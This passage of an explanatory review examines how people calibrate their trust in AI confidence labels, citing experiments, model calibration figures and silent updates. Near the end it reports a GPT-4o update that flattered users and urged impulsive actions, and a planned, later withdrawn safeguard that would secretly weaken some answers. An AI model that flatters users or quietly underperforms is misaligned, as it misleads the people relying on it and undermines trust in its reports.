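Their 60 participants watched two advisers, described as other people taking part online, guess which of two pictures contained a certain kind of alien. In each of 120 trials, both advisers moved a slider from "I don't know" towards "Definitely left" or "Definitely right", and then the true answer appeared. Every 30 trials, participants also saw how many answers each adviser had got right so far and each adviser's average confidence. They then placed 60 bets on trials where the advisers disagreed. They couldn't see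 the pictures, so they had to rely on the two sliders and what they had learned.

In one condition the advisers were equally accurate, but one was calibrated and the other was overconfident by a constant amount. To correct for this, participants should have sided with the calibrated adviser unless the other was more than 15 points surer. On average they switched at a difference of about zero, siding with whoever sounded surer, although individuals varied a lot. In the other condition, one adviser was calibrated and the other underconfident. Participants should have sided with the underconfident adviser unless the calibrated one was more than 15 points surer. Instead, they sided with the calibrated adviser unless the underconfident one was more than about 4 points surer.

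Participants had been paying attention to the advisers' accuracy. When two advisers were equally confident but one was more accurate, participants favoured the more accurate one by about 13 points, close to the ideal 15. They could do this just by remembering who was right more often. To correct for overconfidence, a person has to compare each adviser's accuracy with that adviser's confidence and then apply the difference to every new choice. Participants seem not to have done this, even though the summaries showed them both figures.

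Some features of the experiment may have discouraged correction. The instructions told participants to read the slider as proportional to the adviser's estimated chance of being right, which some may have taken as a reason to believe it. The scale had no numbers, so participants could have mentally stretched or compressed it. They got no feedback while betting, so they couldn't have discovered that taking confidence at face value led to the wrong choice on about a third of the bets. The advisers were also presented as human. Stanciu and Fiser want a replication with larger differences before ruling out that people were following confidence and only weakly perceiving accuracy.

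### What happens without outcomes

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the role of feedback. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability. Some of them then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. For each student, the model argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. The fifth conversation was about the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for a wrong answer. The researchers told a random half of the students the correct answer after each conversation.

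| Share who adopted the assistant's wrong answer in the fifth conversation | Always right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes shown | 67% | 21% |
| No outcomes shown | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw outcomes relied on the assistant more if it had been right before than if it had been wrong. Students who didn't see outcomes relied on it about equally in both cases (38% and 48%, a difference within the range of chance). The pattern was the same for students who got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. Among those who saw outcomes, 25% followed the hint if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong, compared with 19% and 16% among those who didn't.

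These assistants differed far more than any miscalibrated AI differs from a calibrated one. If people can't tell an assistant that is always right from one that is always wrong, they are unlikely to notice a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy. They may have had some sense of the difference, since participants in an earlier experiment without feedback rated the assistant that had always been wrong as making more errors than the one that had always been right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But 89% still sided with the assistant that had always been wrong on the final question, compared with 90% for the one that had always been right.

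Feedback seems to work mainly by reducing trust. In the experiment where everyone saw outcomes, the assistant that was right half the time persuaded 77% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. Reliance was high from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to begin wary and trust the assistant more as it proved reliable. Even after four wrong answers in a row, 61% of participants let the bad assistant change their mind on a question they were unsure about.

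The design also made agreement useless as a sign of the assistant's accuracy. The researchers picked the first four questions so that each participant had been confident on all of them and wrong on half, and the assistant agreed with the participant exactly half the time. Outside such a design, agreement is often a useful clue, because most people are right more often when they feel sure. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants told good advisers from bad without any feedback, using agreement or how plausible an adviser's estimates looked. People can therefore learn about an adviser without seeing outcomes, though these methods depend on what they already know.

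Other work suggests the same. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined three studies that had kept trial-by-trial data. Participants came to side with a better-performing AI over time only when they got informative signals. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants got AI recommendations but no explicit feedback. As a group, they showed no learning over the course of the task.

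### Confidence discourages checking

People at work can often find out whether an answer was right if they are willing to take the time. Sah and colleagues studied this in a second experiment with 377 people and five photographs. Some people got free feedback on the adviser, some got none, and some could buy it before each photograph for one lottery ticket. They could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

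People who got no feedback moved 93% of the way towards confident advisers and 60% of the way towards unconfident ones. The adviser's accuracy made no difference, as one would expect. In the group that had to pay for feedback, only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought it, against 53% of those with an unconfident adviser, and the adviser's accuracy had no effect on buying. Those who never paid moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers and 42% towards unconfident ones. Those who did pay moved about two-thirds of the way in both cases, but people who choose to pay for information may differ from those who don't.

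Overconfidence is therefore somewhat harder to detect, because people check confident answers least. The invoice reviewer has the same incentive. If time is short, she will check the figures marked 50% and let those marked 90% through. In her ledger, the 50% answers were right exactly half the time, and the large gap between stated confidence and accuracy was at the 90% label. If she checked only the doubtful invoices, she would conclude that the tool was perfectly calibrated.

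She would do better to check a few randomly chosen answers from each label, including the ones she would normally accept. That means spending time on answers that look fine, and the people in this experiment were mostly unwilling to make that kind of sacrifice unprompted, so an employer may have to require these checks.

### Beliefs that stay put

Even when people get prompt and complete feedback, they often don't change what they say they believe. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI on three tasks of ten trials each. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel-planning questions and 90% of the image questions. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and then rated from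 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

The researchers compared these reports with what Bayes' rule would prescribe. Before each task, participants had said what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. From this one can estimate how many past answers a person's opening belief is worth to her. If she starts at p₀ and that belief is worth S answers, then after c right and f wrong answers she should believe

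p = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Participants moved in the right direction at about half the prescribed rate. They also carried beliefs from one task into the next. Someone whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next about three points higher, although the AI's accuracy on the new task was quite different.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the 7,200 reports did not change at all after feedback, and 76.4% changed by less than five points. Among the reports that did change, updating ran at about 95% of the Bayesian rate. The average of one half therefore reflects people who mostly left the slider where it was and occasionally moved it by about the right amount or more, rather than people who adjusted their beliefs a little after every outcome.

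People who report no change may still have learned something, because the change they should make is often small. For example, someone whose opening belief carries as much weight as ten answers, and who believes after nine answers that the AI is right 60% of the time, should move up to 62% if the tenth answer is right. If she believed 90%, she should move up by only half a point. Anyone who rounds to the nearest five or ten will correctly report no change in either case. Fits to whole sequences of ten reports also suggest that some people round, or wait for evidence to build up before they move. Their occasional large steps would then make up for the small ones they skipped, which could partly explain why the reports that did change look so nearly Bayesian. Some people may also have repeated their answer because they were bored with answering the same question thirty times.

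Some people do seem to have been stuck, though. Those whose reports never moved in all 30 trials saw outcomes just as surprising as everyone else did. Their beliefs missed the AI's true accuracy by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task, while the others' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. Rounding can't easily explain an error as large as the stuck group's. The researchers tested whether traits including AI literacy, general trust in automation and enjoyment of thinking predicted which sequences of reports stayed flat, and none did so reliably. The best predictor of whether a report moved was how far the outcome had been from what the person expected.

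This evidence applies only indirectly to stated confidence, because the simulated AI gave no confidence with its answers. The reports concern how often it was right overall, which is closest to the baseline b in a discount rule. People who are slow to revise that one number would presumably be at least as slow to revise a whole mapping from confidence to accuracy, but nobody has collected such reports for each confidence label.

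### Why the dot task went better

The experiments differ in several respects at once:

| Experiment | What there was to learn | Outcomes shown | Trials | Own view of the question? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot task, overconfident AI | Confidence about 18 points too high on average | After every judgment | 50 | No | Accuracy rose from 55% to 87% |
| City photographs | Confidence 10 points too high or too low | Never | 10, then 30 | Yes | About a quarter noticed |
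| Stanciu and Fiser | Confidence of one adviser 15 points too high or too low | While watching, not while betting | 120, then 60 | No | No correction |
| Fregosi and colleagues | No steady bias | None described | 20 | Yes | People followed the labels |
| Jones and colleagues, third experiment | Assistant always right or always wrong | To half the participants | 4, then 1 | Yes | Learning only with outcomes |
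| Biswas and colleagues | AI right 30%, 60% or 90% of the time | After every trial | 10 per task | Yes | Beliefs moved at half the Bayesian rate |

Participants did not see outcomes with the city photographs, which is enough to explain the failure there, and the bias was also smaller. They could compare the AI with their own view, but that view was wrong about a third of the time. The results so far are consistent with each other. People learn when they see outcomes, and mostly don't when they have to rely on their own judgment to assess the AI.

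Stanciu and Fiser's result doesn't fit this pattern. Their participants failed to correct for the bias, even though they saw more than twice as many outcomes as people in the dot task, faced a bias of similar size, and had no opinion of their own that could interfere. Something other than the size of the bias, the amount of feedback or the number of trials must explain why the two results differ.

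Lack of practice is one possible reason people fail to learn or apply a correction. People in the dot task got feedback on their own paid decisions, whereas those in the alien task watched for 120 trials, with only occasional attention checks, and made decisions only after the feedback had stopped. They also had to keep track of two advisers.

The other possible explanation is that a simple cut-off was enough in the dot task. No cut-off would have helped in the alien task, because the same slider position meant different things depending on who had set it, and the right choice depended on the size of the difference. This explanation fits both results. If it is right, people are good at learning which labels to act on but much worse at learning how accurate each label is, so experience alone is unlikely to teach users a discount rule they can apply to new decisions.

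Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle this. Researchers would give people a single AI whose "90%" answers are right 75% of the time, show them every outcome, pay them for their decisions, and at the end ask what accuracy they expect at each confidence level.

### Reviewers who rarely learn outcomes

Most people who use AI at work are in a situation more like the one with the city photographs than the one with the dots. Jones and colleagues give several reasons. People tend to ask an AI about things they don't know, so they can't spot its errors. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and when a business decision fails, the advice is usually only one of many possible causes. Some questions, such as historical and political ones, never get a definite answer.

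A reviewer who hears about outcomes often hears only about errors. If she approves a wrong figure from the AI, a supplier may complain. She also gets a complaint if she replaces a correct figure with a wrong one, but it looks like her own error, and she may never realize that the AI was right. She therefore hears about the AI's failures and her own, but rarely about the AI's successes.

She can still learn something from how often she and the tool agree. Suppose she reads some of the invoices herself, is right 90% of the time whatever the label, and never makes the same mistake as the tool. She will agree with it on about 68% of the figures marked 90%, 54% of those marked 70% and 45% of those marked 50%, while the true accuracies are 75%, 60% and 50%. She learns correctly that figures with higher labels are more often right, but she underestimates the tool's accuracy at every level because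 she counts her own mistakes against it. If she and the tool tend to misread the same smudged digits, they will agree on wrong figures and she will overestimate its accuracy instead.

No field study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether professional reviewers, or people who rate AI outputs for a living, learn to correct for stated confidence. The nearest evidence comes from interviews in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, in which radiologists who used AI to read chest X-rays described learning its typical errors over time. One with seven years' experience said that "we learn where it often gets things wrong" and that they recheck those findings more carefully. This is a sensible correction, but it is based on the type of finding, not the AI's stated confidence. The interviews also can't show whether the error patterns radiologists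 remember match the AI's actual errors.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely about an AI that flags possible bleeding inside the skull. Thirty-three said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading, and two said they trusted it when it disagreed. This suggests that radiologists rely heavily on agreement to judge the AI when they seldom learn the outcome. Their distrust may be a reasonable lesson from experience, because only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and a radiologist who has dismissed many false alarms has good reason to doubt the next alarm. But a radiologist who always trusts her own reading over the AI's won't learn when the AI was right unless someone follows up the patient and tells her.

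## Where a single correction misfits

The radiologist who learned to recheck the kinds of findings an AI often gets wrong in effect has a separate correction for each kind. A person who uses one correction for everything can be badly misled, even by an AI that never changes.

Suppose a tool states 90% confidence in every answer. It is right on 95% of routine items and 60% of hard ones, and 70% of the work is routine, so overall it is right 84.5% of the time (0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60). A reviewer who checks a fair sample and keeps one tally for all items will learn to read 90% as 84.5%. That figure is correct on average, but it is too low for routine items and too high for hard ones.

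| How she reads the 90% label | Routine items (95% right) | Hard items (60% right) | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At face value | 5 points too low | 30 points too high | 12.5 points |
| As 84.5% | 10.5 points too low | 24.5 points too high | 14.7 points |

The correction has made her average error slightly larger. It helps only when large errors are given more weight, as in the average squared error, which falls by about a tenth.

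A calibration check that pools all the items would give her an expected calibration error of zero, because the answers she reads as 84.5% likely to be right are right 84.5% of the time. But she still makes poor decisions about which items to redo. If she redoes any item she thinks is less than 80% likely to be right, she redoes nothing and accepts wrong answers on two in five hard items. If her threshold is 90%, she redoes everything, including routine items that hardly need it. Someone who expected 95% accuracy on routine items and 60% on hard ones would redo only the hard ones at either threshold.

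If a colleague then takes over some of the easy work and the mix becomes half easy and half hard, the tool's average accuracy falls to 77.5%. The reviewer's 84.5% is now 7 points too high overall, although the tool hasn't changed. If hard items make up a share h of the work, accuracy is 95 − 35h, which equals 90 when h is one seventh. A team with a smaller share of hard items would find the tool underconfident, and a team with a larger share would find it overconfident. Each team would be right about its own work, but its advice would mislead the other team.

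### How much calibration varies between tasks

Real models vary their stated confidence, but often by less than their accuracy varies. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models six sets of questions and asked for confidence as a number. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of answers right. The results differed greatly between tests, as those for three models from 2025 show: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies have released newer models since.

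| Average confidence minus accuracy, in points | Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on reading passages | −16 | −22 | −6 |
| Science trivia | −5 | −15 | −2 |
| Guessing a person's age at death | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| True-or-false trivia | +8 | −3 | +14 |
| Logic puzzles from a law school test | +26 | −15 | +1 |
| Rating supplied answers, about half of them false | +44 | +2 | +8 |

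Someone who used Claude Sonnet 4 on reading passages would learn to add 16 points to its stated confidence. On the logic puzzles, where its stated confidence averaged 71% and it was right 45% of the time, she would then expect 88% accuracy. She would be off by 42 points, compared with 26 if she had taken the stated confidence at face value.

The logic puzzles were hard for Claude Sonnet 4 but not for o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which each got about 97% right. A person therefore can't tell from a question alone whether it is a hard one, and has to know what is hard for the model she is using.

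Models tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues call this a hard-easy effect, a term from research on human judgment. They explain that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes too little when accuracy changes. Some of the pattern is arithmetic, since a model that is right 98% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 2 points. The question format may also matter. On the reading, science and logic tests, the models had to divide 100% among several options, and o3 was underconfident by at least 15 points on each. On the other tests, the models gave a single number, and o3's confidence was within 4 points of its accuracy.

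To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, the researchers asked models to guess when an American of a given age and sex would die. The models also gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers took the right probabilities from official life tables. The models' average confidence was 34% for the 1-year range, where the true figure was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

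Overconfidence rose much less with difficulty in models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Each 10 points of added difficulty raised their overconfidence by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 7.3 for chat models. Some reasoning models may have memorised the life tables, which are public. About 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3 clearly used specific values from the tables. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly ever used them, and their overconfidence also rose slowly, by 1.8 and 3.3 points. A single correction should therefore fit reasoning models better than chat models on a task like this one, though it can still fail when the task changes, as the table above shows.

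### Very hard and fairly easy questions in 2026

Newer models show the same contrast. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 experts, with a public leaderboard of accuracy and calibration error. The calibration error here is a root-mean-square figure, which squares the gaps before averaging them and so gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does. These results date from May 2026:

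| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44% | 38% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 41% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24% | 67% |

Scale Labs describes the errors as systematic overconfidence, but models with similar accuracy can need very different corrections. By autumn 2026 the leaderboard included another model whose accuracy, 46.5%, was almost the same as Gemini's but whose calibration error was only 20%.

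Recent models can be well calibrated on easier questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. Both models answered about 91% or 92% correctly, with an ECE of 4.8 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.9 for DeepSeek Flash. These figures are rough because each model gave only eight or nine wrong answers, but they are far below the errors on the exam. A user who had learned to distrust a model on research-level problems would be wrong to distrust it as much on trivia.

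The exam probably exaggerates the overconfidence. Its organisers accepted a question only if several leading models failed it, which favours questions that models get confidently wrong. Wrong answer keys also exaggerate overconfidence, because a model that confidently gives the correct answer is marked wrong. When Meyer and colleagues checked the trivia by hand, they found correct answers marked as errors, and fixing these raised measured accuracy by three or four points. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) reports a 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

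A low calibration error on a hard exam can also be misleading. In April 2025, Han, Lee and colleagues noticed in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that the two models had much lower calibration errors on the exam than their predecessors, and asked whether they were really better calibrated. If a model simply stated lower confidence about everything, its calibration would improve on a test it mostly fails and worsen on tests it mostly passes. The o3 results from Michael and colleagues fit this pattern. The model's confidence was 15 to 22 points too low on three tests where it was right at least 96% of the time.

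A bilingual user who has learned which questions to doubt in English can't rely on that knowledge when she switches language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested ten models in English and African languages, and found that the questions models got right in English were often not the ones they got right in the African languages. The correlation between correctness in English and in the African languages was 0.35 on one test and 0.15 on another.

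### Numbers, phrases and tone

Even for a single answer, the stated confidence depends on how someone asks for it. Meyer and colleagues had the model either give a number along with its answer or judge, in a second request, the probability that its earlier answer was true. When DeepSeek Flash gave the number with its answer, its confidence was close to its accuracy. When it judged the same answers afterwards, its confidence averaged 78%, although 91% of them were correct. A person using a tool that asks this model the first way would need no correction, but with a tool that asks the second way, they would have to add 13 points.

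Smaller changes, such as rewording the request for confidence, also matter. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded this second request, for example by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracting it from 100%. Confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that written confidence changed with the wording of the request, though less so for larger models. Users of a finished product seldom see that wording, so they can't take it into account.

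Some biases are large enough to persist when the prompt is reworded. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the written confidence of five models with their internal probabilities. Average written confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the internal probabilities. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead, every model stayed overconfident, and in four of the five the figures moved by less than 10 points. One of them, Google's small Gemma-3-4B, got 16% of the questions right. For a model this inaccurate, heavily discounting its stated confidence is a sound rule however the prompt is worded.

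Many answers come with no confidence number, so people judge from the tone. The best evidence on this uses older models. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o with the models' ordinary explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. People's estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. Lowering every estimate would correct that overestimate, but it wouldn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

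In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People's estimates rose with the stated confidence, but also with length. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, the short ones had 24 to 34, and the briefest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People trusted the long explanations most, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with them (AUROC 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the briefest version).

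In terms of the straight-line rule described earlier, people were adding a third quantity:

expected log-odds = b + w × stated log-odds + v × length

The best value of v here would have been zero, because the extra length carried no information about accuracy, but people used a positive value. Someone who learns a good correction from a tool's short answers may therefore trust its long answers too much, even if the tool expresses confidence in the same words.

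Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a tool that outputs "not sure" when its confidence is low. Among these judgments, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### How people carry a correction from one task to another

People adjust only partly to the kind of task. In the experiments by Dhuliawala and colleagues and by Biswas and colleagues, some of what participants learned about the AI on one kind of question carried over to another.

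Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this on a much larger scale. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate.

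When people revised their expectations of the AI after seeing one of its answers, it was usually because the topics or skills seemed related. A statistical model fitted to the responses predicted that a mistake in chemistry would probably change someone's view of how the AI would do on metabolism, but that a correct answer about a TV sitcom would not affect expectations about arithmetic. Mistakes also changed expectations more often than correct answers did, with a predicted chance of revision of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The researchers deliberately collected more pairs of questions likely to change people's minds, so the gap between these figures is more informative than the figures themselves. A mistake on an easy question could lower expectations for a hard one, while a correct answer to the easy question gave people little to go on.

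This is a reasonable way to judge a person, but it often fails for language models. Llama-2 70B, an older model from Meta, correctly worked out an economic quantity and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked one player's position through a series of swaps on a football team but got a nearly identical question about another player wrong. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

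Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly, because people come to trust them too widely, but the evidence for a difference between models is weak. Their score is higher when people expect success where the model is right and failure where it is wrong, and wrong answers count for more as the stakes rise. For someone who would use a model only if at least 99% sure it was right, GPT-4 scored 0.379, the lowest of eight models, and the much weaker Alpaca scored 0.392, the highest. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so these results mean that when either model was wrong, people put its chance of being right at more than 60%. They trusted both models far too much, and GPT-4 only slightly more than Alpaca.

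A later paper, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), directly tested whether it matters which tasks an AI fails. In its experiment, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, earning 50 cents for each success.

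Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate she had seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell by 6 cents where the error rates called for 20. (Participants had to write the instructions to the tool themselves, which may have made them cautious even when it had done well.)

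The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones. Average bids differed by about a cent, which is within the range of chance, although people who seldom read or watch anything about AI did bid less after seeing five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. These averages cover all the diagrams people bid on. They show that participants lowered their general opinion of the tool by a similar amount in both cases, but not whether those who had seen it fail on complex diagrams became warier of complex diagrams in particular, which a correction fitted to each kind of task would require.

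### When one rule is better than none

A coarse correction can still help. Let g be stated confidence minus accuracy on one kind of work, and let d be the number of points a person subtracts from the stated confidence. Her error is g without the correction and g − d with it, so the correction helps on that kind of work if g has the same sign as d and is more than half as large as d.

A single correction helps on every kind of work if the tool's bias is always in the direction the correction assumes and more than half the size of the correction. It then still helps if the mix of work changes. For example, if a tool is overconfident by 10 points on routine items and 18 on hard ones, subtracting 13 points from its stated confidence leaves errors of 3 and 5 points.

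The tool that always states 90% fails this test because its gap is −5 on routine items and +30 on hard ones. Its user gains from a single correction only on average, and the gain depends on the mix of routine and hard items. If the average gap is G, a correction of d points lowers the mean squared error by d × (2G − d), so it helps only if G is more than half of d. The reviewer's correction is 5.5 points, so she does better without it if hard items make up less than about 22% of her work.

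Adding 15 points to o3's confidence helps on some tests and hurts on others. It brings average confidence to within a point of accuracy on the science and logic tests, and cuts the error on reading passages from 22 points to 7. But it raises the error on true-or-false trivia from 3 points to almost 12, and on the age-at-death task from nearly zero to 15. For individual answers, the shift would have to be in log-odds. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence is far too high on some tests and far too low on others, so no single shift would help on all six.

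If routine and hard items look the same to a reviewer, she can do no better than use one rule for both. Her best estimate for each item is then 84.5%, provided the mix stays the same. Using one rule makes her estimates worse only if she could have told the items apart, as she could with typed and handwritten invoices.

Keeping separate tallies requires more checking, but how much more depends on how much the kinds differ in accuracy. In the 90% example, the single rule is off by 10.5 points on routine items and 24.5 on hard ones, and an estimate from five checked items of each kind would typically be closer. If the tool were instead right on 75% of one kind and 80% of the other, with equal numbers of each, a single rule would be off by only 2.5 points, and she would have to check 250 to 300 items of each kind before separate estimates did better.

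## What a silent update does to a learned correction

Suppose the invoice reviewer has kept separate tallies for typed and handwritten pages and has learned a good correction for each. Her supplier then replaces the model behind the tool. Both corrections are based on the old model, but her screen looks the same as before.

A silent update is a change to the model, or to the system around it, that alters its behaviour without users hearing of it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines the term more narrowly, counting an update as silent only if the company has not disclosed it publicly. However, a change announced only in the developer's release notes is effectively silent for a reviewer who never reads them.

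### How a tool changes under the same name

A company can replace a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) without changing the model's name. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten releases. Abraham and Bucknall traced these from DeepSeek's own release notes, so a developer could have followed them too, but someone using a product built on "deepseek-chat" would have had no reason to read the notes.

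Companies also change the system instructions, the text a model receives before the user's words. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to make its programming tool, Claude Code, less wordy. Combined with other changes to the instructions, this made the tool's code worse, and the company removed it four days later. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust longer explanations more, so an instruction like this may also change how sure a tool seems.

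Routing sends a request to a different model from the one the user chose. Serving faults are mistakes in the software and hardware that run a model. Nobody intends these faults, so they can't be announced in advance.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for model changes from the outside. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to models at 189 endpoints, the addresses other programs use to reach a model, and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the most likely first pieces of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers counted a change only when the averages moved far outside their usual range.

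The researchers found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, which users might expect to be more stable. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one added that it made changes regularly. The method can't show what changed or whether the answers got worse. At least one of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the model's output became text.

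### Three cases and what users heard

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and didn't actively announce it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It gave a first explanation that week. In a fuller one on 2 May, it admitted its release notes had said too little and promised to announce even subtle updates.

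Within a week, users had dealt with the old version, the new one, the new one under different instructions, and the old one again. Anyone who had started to adjust by Sunday was adjusting to a model that was soon withdrawn.

OpenAI gave no figures for accuracy or stated confidence, so we can't tell how inaccurate this update made anyone's correction. But the change was hard to notice. If a model starts to agree with people more often without being right more often, people who judge it by whether it agrees with them will think it has improved. OpenAI's own tests had a similar weakness. The small group of users who tried the new version before release seemed to like it, and the company released it although some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

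Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three serving faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes excluded the most likely next word from a model's options.

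Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation, and it didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company said on 12 September that it had found the causes. It declared the incident over on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began, and by then it had also published the full report.

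The routing fault affected some people much more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Two reviewers who used the same tool and had learned the same correction could have had different experiences that month, and each would have had reason to doubt the other's account.

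In the third case, Anthropic deliberately routed some requests to a less capable model. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added automatic checks for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a check flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user got a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

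Unlike these switches, another safeguard was meant to be silent. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage about it from the model's system card, the document that reports its safety tests. On requests about building advanced language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% or more of their requests would have got a weakened answer.

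Researchers protested, and Anthropic gave way within days. It told Fortune (2026) that, starting that week, flagged requests of this kind would visibly go to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it had chosen secrecy. The company said that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be more robust and takes longer to build.

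Anthropic had published this policy, but users couldn't have learned from it which answers were affected. Knowing that some answers are weaker doesn't help a reviewer much if she can't tell which ones. If each answer carries the name of the model that wrote it, she can keep one correction for Fable and another for Opus. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, its apps now show a notice and label the answer with the model's name. In software that other companies build on Fable, the model switches only if the developers set that up, so what users see depends on the developers. The boundary between the two models can also change, as it did when Anthropic updated its biology check in August 2026.

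### Fixed versions and change notices in 2026

Companies that build on a model can partly protect themselves by pinning, which means requesting one fixed version, or snapshot, instead of the version a general name currently points to. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, every Claude model ID is now a pinned snapshot. For models before the 4.6 generation, Anthropic also offers shorter names that point to the most recent snapshot. Google has names for its Gemini models that always point to the latest stable version.

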